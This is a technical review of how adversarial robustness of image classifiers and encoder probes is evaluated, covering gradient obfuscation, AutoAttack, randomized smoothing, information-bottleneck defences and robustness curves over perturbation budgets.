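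Stronger attacks have overturned published claims of robustness. Athalye and colleagues re-tested nine defences, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2018, that were claimed to withstand attackers with full access to the model. Seven relied on gradient obfuscation. The team broke six of these completely and one partially, while staying within the attack budgets set in the original papers.

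Carlini and colleagues see no justification for studying an attacker who is unaware of the defence. They ask for adaptive attacks, designed with knowledge of the finished defence to target its particular weaknesses. The Hamiltonian Monte Carlo results of Kuzina and colleagues assume an unaware attacker, since their main attack ignores the sampling step. RAVEN's evaluation falls short for a different reason, since its attack never uses the probe.

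Athalye and colleagues also reject limits on computing time. They argue that if two models are otherwise equally robust, one is not more robust just because finding an adversarial example for it takes ten seconds instead of one. *Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020) also distinguishes raising adversarial accuracy from making the attack harder to carry out, and adds that it is not easy to tell which of the two a defence has done.

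### How gradients mislead an attack

One cause of obfuscation is an operation with no useful derivative. Thermometer encoding, one of the nine defences, replaces each pixel value with a string of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes six ones followed by four zeros. A tiny change to the pixel usually leaves the string unchanged, so the gradient is usually zero. The developers built a special attack for such inputs and measured 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031. Athalye and colleagues used the real encoding to compute predictions but a smooth approximation to compute gradients. With this method, which they call backward pass differentiable approximation, accuracy fell to 0%.

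Long computations also make gradient-based attacks harder, because gradients can shrink to nothing or explode as they pass back through many steps. PixelDefend passes each image through a generative model that moves it towards more probable images before classification. Its developers dismissed an attack on the whole system as impractical for this reason. Athalye and colleagues treated the cleaning step as if it left the image unchanged when they computed gradients, and accuracy dropped to 9%. The same approach would be worth trying on the Hamiltonian Monte Carlo defence, by running the sampler forwards but treating the corrected code as equal to the encoder's code when computing gradients. Its success would depend on how far the sampler moves the code.

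A linear probe can also mask gradients even when the encoder does not. In the gradient of the cross-entropy loss, the weight vector $w_k$ has the coefficient $p_k - \mathbf{1}[k=y]$. Multiplying the probe's weights and offsets by 100 changes no prediction, so the true adversarial accuracy stays the same, but it pushes $p_y$ towards 1 and every coefficient towards 0. In 32-bit arithmetic, once the true class's logit exceeds every other logit by more than about 104, the other probabilities round to zero, so the gradient is exactly zero and PGD stays at its starting point.

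*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) describes a CIFAR-10 classifier with 81.3% clean accuracy and a gradient that was zero in almost every entry. The paper's improved version of PGD, using cross-entropy, reduced accuracy only to 79.7%, while its full set of attacks reduced it to 40.2%. Dividing the classifier's scores by a constant made ordinary PGD much more effective. A probe fitted for a long time to well-separated codes can develop large weights, so dividing its scores by 10, 100 and 1,000 before an attack is a simple precaution.

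### Why random codes are a special problem

An encoder that draws its code at random computes

$$z = \mu(x) + \sigma(x)\odot\eta, \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I),$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation that the network outputs, and $\odot$ multiplies them coordinate by coordinate. Each pass uses a new $\eta$ and gives a different gradient. PGD then follows a direction that would have raised the loss for one draw but may not raise it for the next.

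Averaging solves much of this. The gradient of the expected loss equals the expected gradient, so at each step the attacker can draw $T$ codes and use

$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_\eta\big[L(x,y,\eta)\big] \approx \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla_x L(x,y,\eta_t).$$

Expectation over transformation averages the gradient over many random draws. Suppose that for some pixel the average gradient is 1, and the random draws add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 3. A single gradient has the right sign about 63% of the time. Averaging 25 gradients cuts the standard deviation of the noise to 0.6, so the result has the right sign about 95% of the time.

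Stochastic activation pruning is a defence that randomly switches off units in a network. Its developers had tested it with a single gradient step. Athalye and colleagues used an attack that averaged over just ten random draws at each step, and it reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0% at a budget of 0.031. Even when they counted an attack as successful only if the network misclassified the image in all ten runs, accuracy was below 10%. They also reduced accuracy from 32.8% to 0.0% against a defence that randomly resizes and pads images. Its developers had described an attack over a larger set of random choices as computationally impossible.

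Carlini and colleagues suggest fixing the random draw and attacking again to test whether randomness is what stops an attack. If the attack still fails, something else is wrong with it. Reading the mean code of a VAE similarly removes the randomness, but it doesn't fix a saturated probe or a very uneven loss surface.

### AutoAttack's four attacks

Croce and Hein noticed that even researchers who tried to follow the published advice could end up with poor evaluations, since every attack had settings to tune. In the same paper, they introduced AutoAttack, which has no settings for the user to choose. Two of its components are versions of PGD.

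Ordinary PGD uses a fixed step size, and its loss tends to level off after a few steps, so running many steps is weak evidence of a thorough search. APGD with cross-entropy runs for 100 steps, starting with a step size of twice the perturbation budget. At set checkpoints, it halves the step size if fewer than 75% of recent steps raised the loss or if the best loss has stalled, then continues from the best point so far. This catches failures caused by a badly chosen step size, but large logits can still make the attack fail.

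**APGD with the difference of logits ratio.** This attack replaces cross-entropy with

$$\mathrm{DLR} = -\frac{s_y - \max_{j\neq y} s_j}{s_{(1)} - s_{(3)}},$$

where $s_{(1)}$ and $s_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest scores. Multiplying all scores by a constant changes the top and bottom equally, so large probe weights no longer hide the gradient. AutoAttack uses a version that aims at nine wrong classes in turn and also needs the fourth-highest score. It therefore can't test a yes-or-no probe, such as the CelebA probes for baldness or lipstick. For those, the plain margin between the two scores gives a direction that doesn't vanish when the softmax saturates.

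**FAB** uses a linear approximation of the boundary between two classes to search for the smallest change that alters the prediction, instead of raising the loss inside a ball. It uses gradients of the scores and can succeed on some models where the gradient of the loss is useless.

Square Attack is a random search that makes up to 5,000 queries and uses only the model's scores, not its gradients. It can therefore find adversarial examples even when the model's gradients don't help locate them.

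AutoAttack counts an image as broken if any of its four attacks succeeds. The next table gives some of Croce and Hein's results, which show why they included such different methods. The figures are accuracies in percent for models by Pang, Chan, Xiao, Mądry and their respective colleagues. The L∞ budget is 8/255 for the first two models, 0.031 for the third and 0.3 for the fourth, an MNIST model.

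| Model | No attack | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | FAB | Square | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pang, CIFAR-10 | 93.5 | 89.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 35.8 | 0.0 |
| Chan, CIFAR-10 | 93.8 | 2.1 | 0.5 | 58.1 | 71.4 | 0.3 |
| Xiao, CIFAR-10 | 79.3 | 40.0 | 32.3 | 79.3 | 20.4 | 18.5 |
| Mądry, MNIST | 98.5 | 90.6 | 90.6 | 93.7 | 88.6 | 88.5 |

Pang's model has no robustness at this perturbation budget, but it would have appeared almost perfectly robust if tested only with attacks on the cross-entropy loss. On Xiao's model, FAB found no adversarial examples, and random search worked better than any gradient-based attack.

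AutoAttack gave a lower accuracy than the original paper reported for 48 of 49 models without randomness, and its result for the other model was 0.03 points higher. For 13 models, it lowered the accuracy by more than 10 points. For classifiers with randomness, Croce and Hein average 20 gradients at each APGD step and leave out FAB, because it stops so close to the decision boundary that a small random variation can reverse the misclassification. This version lowered one model's accuracy from the reported 52.8% to 26.3%.

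Square Attack alone lowered accuracy below the originally reported figure on all nine MNIST models in the study, and it was usually the strongest of the four attacks. The digit scores for the VAEs (AVAE, the Smooth Encoder and Kuzina's models) come from PGD, so it would be useful to add a gradient-free attack like Square. It might lower the scores by only a couple of points, as it did for Mądry's model, but nobody can tell from the PGD figure alone.

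Croce and Hein offer AutoAttack as a minimal test and don't claim that it is the strongest possible attack. Carlini and colleagues had already warned that running existing attacks with default settings is not enough, because those settings were developed against older defences. These positions are compatible, since a fixed attack makes results comparable and removes some opportunities for error, while an adaptive one is more likely to find a weakness peculiar to one model. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) reports that RobustBench covered more than 120 defended models and listed each one's accuracy under AutoAttack and its best known accuracy. The second figure would be largely redundant if AutoAttack always found the lowest value.

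### The information-bottleneck models

Information-bottleneck models are a good test of this view because they combine random codes, a linear classifier and very strong claims. The idea is to train an encoder whose code $Z$ reveals as much as possible about the label $Y$ and as little as possible about the input $X$. It maximises

$$I(Z;Y) - \beta\, I(Z;X),$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one variable reveals about another, and $\beta$ sets how strongly to compress. These quantities are usually too hard to compute. Alemi, Fischer and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck*, replaced them with bounds and trained networks to minimise

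$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}\big[-\log p(y|z)\big] + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z|x)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0,I)\big).$$

This is close to the VAE objective, except that the model predicts the image's label instead of rebuilding the image. For MNIST, the encoder produced a random code of 256 numbers, and a linear layer predicted the digit from it.

Compression slightly improved ordinary accuracy. The best model had a 1.13% error rate on MNIST, compared with 1.38% for a standard network, and the best settings kept roughly 10 to 100 bits of information about the image. With much stronger compression, the code carried fewer than the 3.3 bits needed to distinguish ten digits, and the error rate rose sharply.

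Alemi and colleagues also reported that the models were significantly more robust to adversarial examples. Their intuitive explanation is that each image maps to a distribution of codes rather than a single point, so a small, peculiar change to the image is less likely to affect the prediction. But this randomness also makes a single gradient unreliable, so a weak attack could produce the same result even if the models were no more robust.

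Later papers made stronger claims for the Conditional Entropy Bottleneck (CEB), which compares each code distribution with a Gaussian for the image's class instead of one Gaussian for all classes. A parameter $\rho$ sets the compression, and lower values compress more. Fischer and Alemi (2020), in *CEB Improves Model Robustness*, found that CIFAR-10 models became more robust as $\rho$ fell, without losing accuracy compared with an uncompressed network. They also reported that CEB models beat an adversarially trained network, even on the attack that network was trained against. *The Conditional Entropy Bottleneck* (2020) describes a model with 97.5% clean accuracy that beat Mądry's adversarially trained network under L2 and L∞ PGD at almost every budget.

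Those results would be remarkable if they held up, since the CEB models were trained without adversarial examples. The 97.5% model was even more robust to adversarial examples made on two other networks, which is some evidence against gradient obfuscation because such examples often fool models with obfuscated gradients. However, one of the two networks was another CEB model, whose gradients could also have been obfuscated.

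Korshunova and colleagues, including Alemi, re-tested both kinds of model. On MNIST they first used the fast gradient sign method at budgets of 0.2, 0.35 and 0.5, with ten random seeds for each setting. As before, the compressed models did much better than the uncompressed baseline. But their accuracy stayed above 10%, the rate expected from guessing among ten digits, even at a budget of 0.5, which lets an attacker turn every image grey. The attack had therefore missed damaging images that certainly existed. A single-step attack can fail for several reasons, so this check alone didn't identify the cause.

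The team then ran PGD with 40 steps at a budget of 0.2 and increased the number of random restarts, which reduced accuracy to zero. At a budget of 0.1, enough restarts made the compressed models less robust than the baseline.

Restarts can greatly lower the measured adversarial accuracy. If a single run has a 5% chance of breaking a particular image, ten independent runs break it with probability $1 - 0.95^{10}$, or 40%, and a hundred with probability 99.4%. A researcher who ran PGD once would usually count this image as robust, although it isn't. On Mądry's networks, however, runs from many starting points reached similar losses.

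On CIFAR-10, some uncompressed networks with no defence scored higher than Mądry's adversarially trained network, which had a reported accuracy of 45.8%. The attack used the PGD settings from Mądry's work, with 20 steps and one restart. Korshunova and colleagues had trained the undefended networks for 1,000 epochs without regularisation, and these networks overfitted. Very large logits and a saturated softmax are a likely explanation for the high accuracy, though the paper doesn't isolate the cause.

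The team then used a stronger series of attacks. They first ran APGD with cross-entropy and with the DLR loss, each with 100 steps and 5 restarts, and then MultiTargeted, which aims at different wrong classes, with 200 steps and 10 restarts. The undefended networks fell to 0% accuracy, while the best CEB model, with $\rho = 2$, kept 15.8%. Other CEB models did worse, and results varied widely between seeds even with the same settings. The team had already excluded runs that collapsed to chance.

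The 15.8% score is probably too high. It is the highest among many trained models, and every attack in the series used gradients, although the paper describes the series as a mixture of AutoAttack and MultiTargeted. Plots of the loss around test images for this model showed large flat regions, where gradients of the cross-entropy give an attacker little guidance. Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, would have been a natural next test. Korshunova and colleagues acknowledge that imperfect attacks may account for some of the variation between seeds.

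They also examined the theory in a toy problem with two inputs. The sign of $x_1$ always gives the label, and $x_1$ ranges from -10 to 10, so an attacker usually has to change it a lot to flip its sign. The sign of $x_2$ agrees with the label 90% of the time, and a change of 1 is enough to flip it. An ideal bottleneck would pass on only the sign of $x_1$, which is one bit, and ignore $x_2$. The trained bottleneck model used both inputs, and changing $x_2$ by 1 made it misclassify inputs. Training with the approximate objective therefore didn't reliably remove the fragile feature, even where compression ought to.

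They conclude that bottlenecks alone are not a strong defence and that obfuscation probably inflated the earlier results. They call it inconclusive whether bottlenecks improve on an undefended network at all, because some CEB models were significantly better than the baseline on CIFAR-10 under the strongest attack. More recently, *Tighter Bounds on the Information Bottleneck with Application to Deep Learning* (Weingarten, Yakhini and colleagues, 2024) proposes a new bound and again claims a significant gain in adversarial robustness. Given the CEB results, such a claim needs evidence about obfuscation as well as a high score.

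Freezing one of these encoders and fitting a new probe to it would remove any obfuscation that came from large weights in the original linear layer, but not obfuscation from the encoder, because every probe's gradient passes back through the same $J_f(x)^\top$.

### Checks on the attack

Some tests can reveal a failing attack even when the true adversarial accuracy is unknown. The table lists five warning signs from Athalye and colleagues and two checks from Carlini and colleagues, one on search effort and one on transfer.

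| Test | What should happen if the attack works |
|---|---|
| Compare PGD with a single step | PGD breaks more images |
| Compare attacks with and without gradients | Gradients help |
| Increase the budget | The attack breaks more images |
| Remove the budget | The attack breaks every image |
| Try 100,000 or more random points in the ball | They reveal no failures that PGD missed |
| Double the number of steps | Accuracy hardly changes |
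| Reuse adversarial examples from a similar, undefended model | They break fewer images than a direct attack |

For a probe on a Smooth Encoder, the similar undefended model could be a probe on an ordinary VAE with the same architecture. *Defense Through Diverse Directions* suggests that high accuracy under gradient-based attacks but only fair accuracy under gradient-free ones points to some real robustness and some obfuscation.

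The colour-MNIST results might not hold if the number of attack steps were doubled. Search effort had made a large difference in the Smooth Encoders paper, yet the AVAE paper used fewer than half as many steps. A plot of accuracy against steps and restarts would show whether that was enough. No number of steps is enough in every case. Carlini and colleagues say that attacks on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 generally converge within 100 or 1,000 steps, but they cite a case that needed a million.

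Carlini and colleagues call their checklist neither necessary nor sufficient, because some of the best defences don't satisfy every item and some useless ones probably would. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) studied a defence of the second kind, parametric noise injection, in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*. It adds Gaussian noise to a network's weights or activations and learns how much to add. Its developers had reported that it showed none of Athalye's five warning signs.

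Popovic and colleagues adversarially trained ResNet-50 image classifiers on 100 ImageNet classes, both with and without the noise. These are the accuracies in percent for noise added to the weights, with one learned noise level per layer. The averaged attack uses 25 gradients at each step.

| Budget | No noise, PGD | With noise, PGD | With noise, averaged PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 65.4 | 70.3 | 62.7 |
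| 4/255 | 50.9 | 60.6 | 44.5 |

The noise seemed to add 5 to 10 points under ordinary PGD, but the noisy networks were less robust than the plain ones under the averaged attack. The other ways of adding noise gave the same pattern, and so did a transformer, though with smaller differences.

Such a model could pass the checklist because noise weakens gradient attacks without making them useless. PGD can still reduce accuracy more than a single step does (to 70.3% against 77.6% at the smaller budget), and larger budgets still break more images. The list mostly compares attacks with one another, and a defence that weakens several of them moderately can leave their order unchanged. Popovic and colleagues relied on the earlier paper's report that its own models passed, so they didn't show the pass and the failure on the same network. They recommend adding averaged gradients to the list, but say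 that this may not catch every case either.

### Randomized smoothing

Attacks can only push an upper bound down. Randomized smoothing gives a lower bound, but for a different classifier. Take a probe with its encoder, $h$, and define a new classifier that predicts whichever class $h$ chooses most often on noisy copies of the image:

$$g(x) = \arg\max_k \Pr_{\eta\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)}\big[h(x+\eta) = k\big].$$

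Suppose $h$ chooses the correct class on a share $p > 1/2$ of the noisy copies. If an attacker moves the image by $\delta$, the whole cloud of copies moves with it. When the move is small compared with $\sigma$, the old and new clouds overlap heavily, and the share can't change much. The lowest it can reach is

$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \|\delta\|_2/\sigma\big),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard Gaussian. This stays above one half, and the prediction stays correct, as long as $\|\delta\|_2 < \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p = 0.9$, the safe radius is about 0.64.

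The argument doesn't use gradients or any property of the network, so obfuscation can't affect it. In practice one estimates $p$ from a finite number of noisy copies and uses a cautious lower estimate, so the guarantee holds only with high probability.

The certified accuracy at radius $\varepsilon$ is a lower bound on the L2 adversarial accuracy of the smoothed probe $g$, but not of the ordinary probe $h$. $h$ may misclassify an image that $g$ gets right, or change its answer inside the certified radius. Reporting PGD accuracy for $h$ alongside certified accuracy for $g$ therefore doesn't show that the true adversarial accuracy lies between them. A low certified accuracy may also mean only that the encoder handles noisy images badly.

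In *Robustness of Unsupervised Representation Learning without Labels*, Petrov and Kwiatkowska (2022) applied smoothing to linear probes on MOCOv2, a self-supervised image encoder, and on three versions they had briefly fine-tuned on attacked images without using labels. On ImageNet, fine-tuning tripled certified accuracy at a radius of 0.935 but lowered clean accuracy from 67% to between 57% and 60%.

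They also attacked the ordinary probes by changing pictures of cats to make their codes resemble those of dogs, and vice versa. With 3 steps, the attack fooled the probe on the original encoder 34% of the time and the probes on the fine-tuned encoders 15% to 19% of the time. With 50 steps, the rates were 76% for the original encoder and 72% to 76% for the fine-tuned ones. Most of the fine-tuned encoders' apparent advantage had come from stopping the attack early, although the longer attack left more visible distortions in the images for those encoders. These results don't contradict the certificates, which apply to the smoothed classifiers and a different kind of budget.

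The guarantee covers changes to an image only if the noise is added to the image. A bottleneck encoder adds noise to the code, so a similar calculation would guarantee robustness only to small changes in the code. Extending the guarantee to images would also require a bound on how much the code can change when the image does.

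## The case for a curve over budgets

Randomized smoothing gives each image its own safe radius, and the certified accuracy at any budget is the share of images whose radius is larger. An ordinary probe has a similar quantity, though it is rarely possible to compute it exactly. The minimal adversarial distance of an example is the size of the smallest change that makes the probe misclassify it:

$$D_i = \min\{\|\delta\| : h(x_i+\delta) \neq y_i\}.$$

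If the probe misclassifies the unaltered image, no change is needed and $D_i = 0$. An example withstands every attack of size $\varepsilon$ exactly when its distance is larger than $\varepsilon$, so

$$A(\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[D_i > \varepsilon].$$

A score at one budget counts only the distances above that budget. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, an image that fails at 0.11 counts the same as one that fails at 0.4. Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Curves*, call the budget and the norm "somewhat arbitrary choices" and propose plotting the result for every budget instead. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, recommend these curves as the standard way to compare classifiers.

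### The shape of the curve

The true accuracy curve starts at the clean accuracy and never rises as the budget grows. Both papers plot the error rate instead, so their curves start at the clean error and never fall. Göpfert and colleagues also define a margin curve, which starts at zero and shows the share of predictions that change, whether or not they were right.

If measured accuracy rises with the budget, the attack has missed some adversarial examples. Suppose a probe scores 60% at a budget of 0.1 and 65% at 0.2. Every perturbation that worked at 0.1 is still allowed at 0.2, so the attack at 0.2 must have missed adversarial examples for at least 5% of the images. Reusing the successful perturbations from smaller budgets removes the rise, but the attack may still have missed other adversarial examples.

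### Estimating every budget in one run

With PGD, the researcher must run a separate attack for each point on the curve. A minimum-norm attack instead searches for the smallest successful perturbation of each image. The researcher stores that distance for each image and can then find the accuracy at any budget by counting the images whose distance exceeds it. Croce and Hein (2019), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, describe this as an advantage of FAB, which later became one of AutoAttack's four attacks.

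Pintor, Brendel and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*, obtain the distance by letting the budget change during a PGD-like search. Their attack tries to lower the margin $m$ between the true class and its closest rival. Until it finds a misclassified point, it sets the L∞ budget to

$$\varepsilon = \|\delta\|_\infty + \frac{m}{\|\nabla_x m\|_1},$$

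which is where the margin would reach zero if it kept falling at its current rate. With a margin of 0.8 and a gradient whose absolute values add up to 10, the first guess is 0.08. The attack then takes a gradient step and projects the result back into a ball of that size.

Once the attack finds a misclassified point, it shrinks the budget by a small percentage and tries again. If the probe classifies the next point correctly, the attack increases the budget. These adjustments get smaller over the run, so the search settles near the decision boundary, and the attack returns the smallest successful change it found. For two classes and a linear encoder, the first guess at the distance to the boundary would already be exact, ignoring the limits of the pixel range.

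A better search might find smaller changes that fool the probe, so the measured curve, like a PGD score, can overestimate adversarial accuracy but not underestimate it. The curve also never rises as the budget grows, even when the search is poor, so a researcher who uses only this method loses one warning sign of a failed attack, which is accuracy that rises with the budget.

### Colour-MNIST at twice the budget

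The comparison between the Smooth Encoder and AVAE looks very different at a budget of 0.2. The table shows the digit results from Cemgil and colleagues, in percent. The last column is the average accuracy over budgets from 0 to 0.2, using straight lines between the three measured points.

| Encoder | ε = 0 | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.2 | Average height |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AVAE | 97.3 | 88.1 | 54.8 | 82 |
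| Smooth Encoder, trained at radius 0.1 | 94.3 | 89.6 | 1.8 | 69 |
| Both methods together, radius 0.1 | 97.4 | 93.6 | 24.5 | 77 |
| Smooth Encoder, trained at radius 0.2 | 95.7 | 92.6 | 87.3 | 92 |

At an attack radius of 0.1, AVAE has the lowest accuracy in the table. At 0.2, it is far ahead of both encoders trained against attacks of radius 0.1. The Smooth Encoder trained at 0.1 has almost no accuracy left, and combining it with AVAE gives less than half the accuracy of AVAE alone. The choice between AVAE and the combined method would therefore depend on which of the two radii was tested.

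Subtracting the scores at neighbouring budgets gives the share of digits whose measured distance lies between those budgets. Between 0.1 and 0.2, that share is about 88% for the Smooth Encoder trained at 0.1 and 33% for AVAE. Another 55% of AVAE's digits are still classified correctly at 0.2.

The likely reason is the training radius. Smooth Encoder training at radius 0.1 never uses an image at a distance of 0.15, so the objective doesn't directly constrain how the encoder maps one. AVAE trains on images from its own decoder and has no such radius. Cemgil and colleagues also report that the Smooth Encoder's robustness does not extend beyond its training radius, while AVAE's accuracy "degrades gracefully". The colour probes follow the same pattern, with accuracy at 0.2 of 21.8% for this Smooth Encoder and 87.7% for AVAE.

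In these figures, training at radius 0.2 fixes the problem at a budget of 0.2 and also gives higher digit accuracy than training at 0.1, both on clean images and at a budget of 0.1. But the table stops at 0.2, the training radius, so it doesn't show whether this encoder collapses at 0.25, as the other one did beyond 0.1. If it does, AVAE might overtake it.

Risse and colleagues saw a milder version of this in ordinary classifiers. They tested MNIST and Fashion-MNIST models trained to withstand L∞ attacks of 0.1, and both curves changed slope at about that budget. They suggest this could be overfitting to the training budget, since a training method can score well by moving the boundary just past the tested distance. A curve can reveal such overfitting, although it doesn't prevent it.

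### What three points leave open

The average heights in the table depend on joining the points with straight lines. Without that assumption, we know only that the true curve never rises. AVAE's average height could then be from 71% to 93%, and that of the Smooth Encoder trained at 0.1 from 46% to 92%. The lowest values occur if accuracy drops immediately after each measured budget, and the highest if it drops just before the next one. The ranges overlap, so the three points alone don't show which encoder has the higher average.

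If the scores are accurate, the two curves cross at least twice. AVAE is ahead on clean images, the Smooth Encoder is ahead by 1.5 points at 0.1, and AVAE is ahead again at 0.2. The table has no error margins, so it isn't clear whether the small lead at 0.1 would survive retraining or a stronger attack, but AVAE's 53-point lead at 0.2 almost certainly would.

Measurements at 0.12, 0.14, 0.16 and 0.18 would show whether the Smooth Encoder fails suddenly or gradually above 0.1. This matters to a user who expects most alterations to slightly exceed the training radius.

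### Crossing curves in ordinary classifiers

Risse and colleagues compared five small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, one with no defence and four with different kinds of robust training. The table shows their reported error rates converted to adversarial accuracy in percent.

| Training | ε = 1/255 | ε = 4/255 | ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 40 | 1 | 0 |
| Adversarial training | 62 | 32 | 8 |
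| Robust loss | 57 | 43 | 27 |
| Margin regularisation with adversarial training | 58 | 37 | 16 |
| Margin regularisation for several norms | 46 | 26 | 9 |

Among the four defended networks, the adversarially trained one ranks first at 1/255, third at 4/255 and last at 8/255. All three budgets are within the range that researchers commonly use for CIFAR-10.

They also prove that curves can cross any number of times. For any two finite sets of budgets with none in common, there is a dataset and a pair of classifiers such that one classifier has the lower error at every budget in the first set and the other has the lower error at every budget in the second. The proof places the data on a line and gives the classifiers two widely separated boundaries. At small budgets, points near the left boundary are vulnerable only for one classifier, and points near the right boundary only for the other.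 Adjusting the points' distances from the boundaries can make either classifier have the higher error at any chosen budget.

*Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) gives evidence of how often this happens in practice, which a theorem about constructed data doesn't. It uses AutoAttack to rank 20 robust models for CIFAR-10 and 10 for ImageNet at ten budgets. Under L2 on CIFAR-10, 17 of the 20 models moved by at least five places over the range, and under L∞ on ImageNet all ten moved by at least two.

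Some of these changes in ranking are unsurprising. At very small budgets the ranking mostly reflects clean accuracy, and at very large ones most models have close to zero accuracy, so small differences can change their order. Under L∞, just one pair of models reversed order only at budgets above the usual test one.

### Turning the curve into a number

People who need to choose an encoder usually want a number as well as a plot. One option is the area under the curve, which has a simple meaning:

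$$\int_0^\infty A(\varepsilon)\,d\varepsilon = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} D_i .$$

Each example adds $1/N$ to the accuracy until the budget reaches its minimal distance, so the area under the curve is the mean minimal distance. Buzhinsky, Nerinovsky and Tripakis (2020), in *Metrics and Methods for Robustness Evaluation of Neural Networks with Generative Models*, call this mean adversarial severity, a term from earlier work, and contrast it with measures that depend on a budget $\varepsilon$. If the curve stops at a maximum budget, any distance above that maximum counts as equal to it.

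Suppose one encoder keeps 90% accuracy up to a budget of 0.10 and then falls to zero, while another keeps 45% up to 0.20. The usual summaries rank the two encoders differently.

| Summary | 90% up to 0.10 | 45% up to 0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean distance (area) | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Median distance | 0.10 | 0 |
| Accuracy at 0.05 | 90% | 45% |
| Accuracy at 0.15 | 0% | 45% |

The area under the curve can be the same for many modest distances as for a few large ones. Failed searches can also inflate it, because an example for which the attack finds nothing has an infinite measured distance unless the researcher sets a limit. The median is less sensitive to such cases, but it gives only the budget at which accuracy falls to one half. On colour-MNIST, the median distance is above 0.2 for both AVAE and the Smooth Encoder trained at 0.2, so the available data do not show which median is larger. Accuracy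 at a few fixed budgets is the easiest to interpret, but it may not show a collapse between or beyond those budgets.

The choice of the largest budget can reverse a ranking by area under the curve. Over budgets from 0 to 0.2, AVAE has an average accuracy of 82%, compared with 77% for the combined method. Over budgets from 0 to 0.1, the combined method leads with about 96%, compared with about 93% for AVAE.

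Scionis and colleagues propose the Defense Optimality Index, a summary that doesn't require choosing a budget. For each image, they take the largest minimal distance that any model in their collection achieves. These distances define the curve of an imaginary best model, and a real model's index is the area under its own curve divided by the area under the best one. The integration runs until the best curve reaches zero, by which point every other curve has too, so the index ranks models by mean minimal distance. However, a very large distance counts in full, even if a change of that size would alter what the picture shows.

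### How large a change can be

Risse and colleagues suggest judging a budget by the distance between real images of different classes. They measured the smallest such distance in several datasets, after removing duplicates and corrupted images. In L∞ it was 0.88 for MNIST, 0.36 for Fashion-MNIST, 0.27 for CIFAR-10 and 0.07 for a set of German traffic signs. They argue that once the budget reaches this distance, an attacker can turn one image into another of a different class, so no classifier can be accurate and robust on both images.

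The conflict begins at half the distance between the two images. The image midway between them is then within the budget of both, and a classifier can give it only one label, so the classifier fails on at least one of the two. This lowers the limits to 0.44 for MNIST, 0.18 for Fashion-MNIST, about 0.135 for CIFAR-10 and 0.035 for the traffic signs. The common budget of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 is well below that dataset's limit but would be close to the limit for traffic signs.

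These limits are only rough guides. They come from the closest pair in each dataset, so a budget slightly above them may affect only a few images. They can also be too high, because an altered image can look like another class without matching any real image in the dataset. For example, one attack drew a beard on a CelebA face.

*On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification* (Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro, 2026) studies a case where the effect can be calculated exactly. A linear rule with weights $w_\star$ determines the true label, and a linear classifier has learned weights $\hat{w}$. The paper calls an attack consistent if it changes the classifier's prediction without changing the true score $w_\star \cdot x$, so such an attack can only move $x$ at right angles to $w_\star$.

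Let $\theta$ be the angle between the learned weights and the true ones. With an L2 budget, an unrestricted attack needs a change of size $|\hat{w}\cdot x|/\|\hat{w}\|_2$ to reach the classifier's boundary. A consistent attack needs

$$\frac{|\hat{w}\cdot x|}{\|\hat{w}\|_2 \,\sin\theta}.$$

When the angle between the two sets of weights is 30 degrees, a consistent attack needs twice the budget. If the weights point the same way, no consistent attack exists at any budget, because the attacker can change the prediction only by also changing the true label. The ordinary curve of this perfect classifier still falls as the budget grows, but this drop doesn't measure the classifier's quality.

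For Gaussian inputs and labels without noise, Vilucchio and colleagues show that allowing only consistent attacks stretches the curve horizontally. In L2 the accuracy under consistent attacks at budget $\varepsilon$ equals the ordinary adversarial accuracy at $\varepsilon\sin\theta$. Keeping the true score fixed is a stricter condition than keeping the true label fixed, since a score can change without crossing zero. The accuracy under all label-preserving attacks, $A_{\text{label}}$, therefore lies between two points on the ordinary curve:

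$$A(\varepsilon) \le A_{\text{label}}(\varepsilon) \le A(\varepsilon\sin\theta).$$

With an angle of 30 degrees and a budget of 0.2, the accuracy lies between the ordinary accuracies at budgets of 0.2 and 0.1. This range can be wide if the curve is steep.

These formulas don't carry over directly to a probe on a deep encoder, because the probe is linear only in the code and nobody has a formula for the true label of an image. But they give a reason to distrust the curve at large budgets, even for a good classifier. A researcher can show people the attacked images at several budgets and end the curve where those people begin to choose a different label. That point may differ between tasks, since a change that adds a beard to a face may not affect whether it has glasses.

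### Why fixed budgets persist

Risse and colleagues looked at 22 papers on adversarial robustness from three major conferences in 2019 and 2020. Twelve reported results at a single budget, five at a few budgets, and only five over a wide range. Three of those last five were about randomized smoothing, which produces a radius for every image as part of the method.

Part of the explanation is that curves for large models take a great deal of computing, as Risse and colleagues acknowledge, but this objection is weaker now. The largest set of minimum-norm attacks that Scionis and colleagues recommend uses 12,000 forward and backward passes, while AutoAttack used up to 7,566 at a single budget. On 13 models not used to design the attack set, the new attacks were weaker than AutoAttack at the standard L∞ budget, leaving accuracy 0.2 points higher on average. Under L2 they were stronger by 1.5 points.

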